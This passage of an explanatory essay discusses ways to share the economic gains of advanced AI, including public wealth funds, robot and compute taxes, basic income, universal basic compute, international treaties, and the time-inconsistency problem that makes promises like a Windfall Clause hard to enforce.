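It is unclear who would gain from these offers. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the laboratories may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Critics quoted by Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, warn that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. If the public fund held $800 billion in AI shares, it would lose $160 billion from a safety law that lowered their price by a fifth. Voters expecting a dividend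 might then oppose the law, so a scheme to share the benefits of AI more equally could weaken protection against the danger it poses to everyone.

The American government had not adopted the plan by November 2026. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes the president's answer as "I might". The existing measures are more modest. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026) reports that the government took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and that a January 2026 rule gives the Treasury part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales in China. Neither measure pays citizens directly, and the Intel shares came without a board seat.

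### Taxes, basic income and basic compute

A wealth fund needs many years to grow, whereas a tax can raise money at once. OpenAI's paper includes taxes on automation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). A tax on replacing workers with robots is hard to design, because a new company that has never employed anyone has not replaced any workers. Officials could tax computing power more easily, since large data centres are difficult to hide. But a hospital searching for new antibiotics would pay the same tax per hour of computing as an advertising agency, and companies could build their next data centre abroad. South Korea came close to a robot tax in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. Taxes on capital in general are easier to defend as fair if the labour share falls, though they too work best when countries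 act together.

The proceeds could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, around a tenth of the country's output. The $1.4 trillion that Hill and Menke expect from ten years of share sales would fund about five months of payments. In an American experiment that Altman helped to fund, people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked on average a little over an hour a week less than those who received $50. The reduction was small, despite the common objection that people would stop working, and it would hardly matter in an economy where machines did the work.

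Anthropic would tie public support to the unemployment rate. According to Fortune (2026), its June 2026 proposals set out what the government might do if unemployment reached 5 per cent, 10 per cent or an unspecified "unprecedented" level. At the highest level, the options include basic income, public wealth funds and equity sharing. The American rate was 4.3 per cent at the time. A trigger tied to published figures is easy to check and gives officials less room to delay. But the American unemployment rate would not reflect a slow fall in pay like the telephone operators', and it does not cover workers outside the United States.

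Alaska comes closest to having a basic income in law. It puts part of its oil revenue into a permanent fund and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money during a budget crisis. A state senator sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the governor.

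Altman has also suggested universal basic compute, under which everyone would own a share of the computing power that runs a future AI model and could use it, sell it or give it away. If computing became the scarcest thing in the economy, a share of it would hold its value better than a fixed sum of money. The garment worker would probably sell hers, which would give her a basic income that depended on the price of computing. The model's owner would still decide what anyone could do with the model.

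California has taken a small step towards public computing. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and required audits and reports of safety incidents. Tech Policy Press notes that OpenAI opposed the bill and then proposed similar measures in its 2026 paper. A 2025 law set up a group to plan CalCompute, but building it would need separate funding.

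### Sharing across borders

OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund is for American citizens, and the garment worker isn't one. The countries that lead in AI would need a reason to pay people like her, who cannot vote in their elections. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) offers one. Countries far from the frontier may sign a safety treaty only if they get AI technology and resources in return. The paper also reports a suggestion by Dennis and others that leading countries might share to win customers. Certified members of such a treaty could restrict trade in AI products with countries that stayed outside, which gives everyone a reason to keep to the rules. But the bargain lasts only while the leading countries want something from the others.

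*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that countries develop advanced AI together under a treaty, with a mechanism for dividing the benefits fairly among members. Members would also influence what the consortium built, so this is one of the few schemes that shares decisions as well as gains. But the need to prevent misuse might limit who could take part, and security checks could leave poorer members with less influence than their membership was supposed to give them.

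*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a more limited body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop AI systems for people whom the market neglects, adapt them with local partners and distribute them. Member states and development programmes would fund it. Like COVAX, it would be powerless if a government blocked exports. A government could cut off an AI service even faster than a shipment of vaccine, because the system runs in a data centre on that government's territory.

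Medicine offers better precedents. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to top up manufacturers' earnings from vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. In return, the manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The World Bank guaranteed the donors' money, so the companies could build factories without fear that a new government would withdraw it. By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children. Governments could make the same offer for a treatment for ageing, paying only if it worked and its maker sold it cheaply.

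Countries have also tried to reserve part of the supply itself. Under the pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to set aside 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement can take effect only after the members settle the details in an annex and 60 countries ratify the agreement.

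The law of the sea shows how an agreement to share profits can be weakened before there are any profits to share. In 1982 a United Nations convention declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and required mining companies to share their technology and part of their revenue. The United States refused to sign. In 1994, before anybody had mined the seabed commercially, governments dropped the compulsory transfer of technology to persuade rich countries to join.

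### Why an early promise may not bind

Suppose a company promises today to give away a fifth of any annual profit that reaches a trillion dollars. The promise costs almost nothing to make and wins goodwill from employees, customers and legislators. If the company later earns that profit, it will already have benefited from the goodwill, and keeping the promise will cost it $200 billion a year. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out.

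A company that breaks its promise can face strikes, boycotts, lawsuits or a punitive tax. Most of this pressure comes from people the company needs. If AI has replaced its employees, and governments depend on it for revenue and defence, the pressure weakens just as the temptation to break the promise grows. The people who hold the wealth by then may also be different from those who made the promise, and an heir or a new chief executive may feel no obligation to keep it.

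In 2000, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this problem to explain why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century. Rulers who feared revolution could have promised to spend more on the poor, but the poor had reason to expect the spending to stop once the danger passed. The vote gave the poor a way to enforce the bargain afterwards. If this is right, people may need a say in decisions to be able to rely on a promise of money, and a scheme that offers only money is less dependable than it appears.

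Handing over ownership early also makes a promise harder to break. A founder can break a pledge by doing nothing, but taking back shares that other people own requires a new law or a fraud, and would alarm every other shareholder. OpenAI's history is some evidence for this. Its profit cap lasted six years, but the nonprofit's claim on the business survived in a different form because two attorneys general could treat it as charitable property. A Windfall Clause would be stronger if, on the day it signed, the company issued an independent trustee special shares entitled to dividends only when profits passed the threshold.

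The United States has already begun to spread ownership on a small scale. Under a law of July 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, to be invested in funds that track American shares. The scheme is not specific to AI, but if AI companies come to dominate the stock market, those children will own a tiny part of them.

Giving people ownership early can also fail. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people who needed cash sold theirs for very little to buyers who became extremely rich. Alaska avoids this because residents can't sell their right to future dividends. Managers can also dilute existing owners' stakes by issuing new shares to other investors, or keep profits in the business for decades so that owners without votes never receive a dividend.

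Foreign owners are in an even weaker position. If a fund held shares in American AI companies for the people of Bangladesh, it would rely on American courts and on American presidents' willingness to leave it alone. The United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's money after the Taliban took power in 2021. A medicine is harder to take back, because once a factory in Dhaka has the licence, the method and the machines to make it, the garment worker's supply no longer depends on anyone in California keeping a promise.
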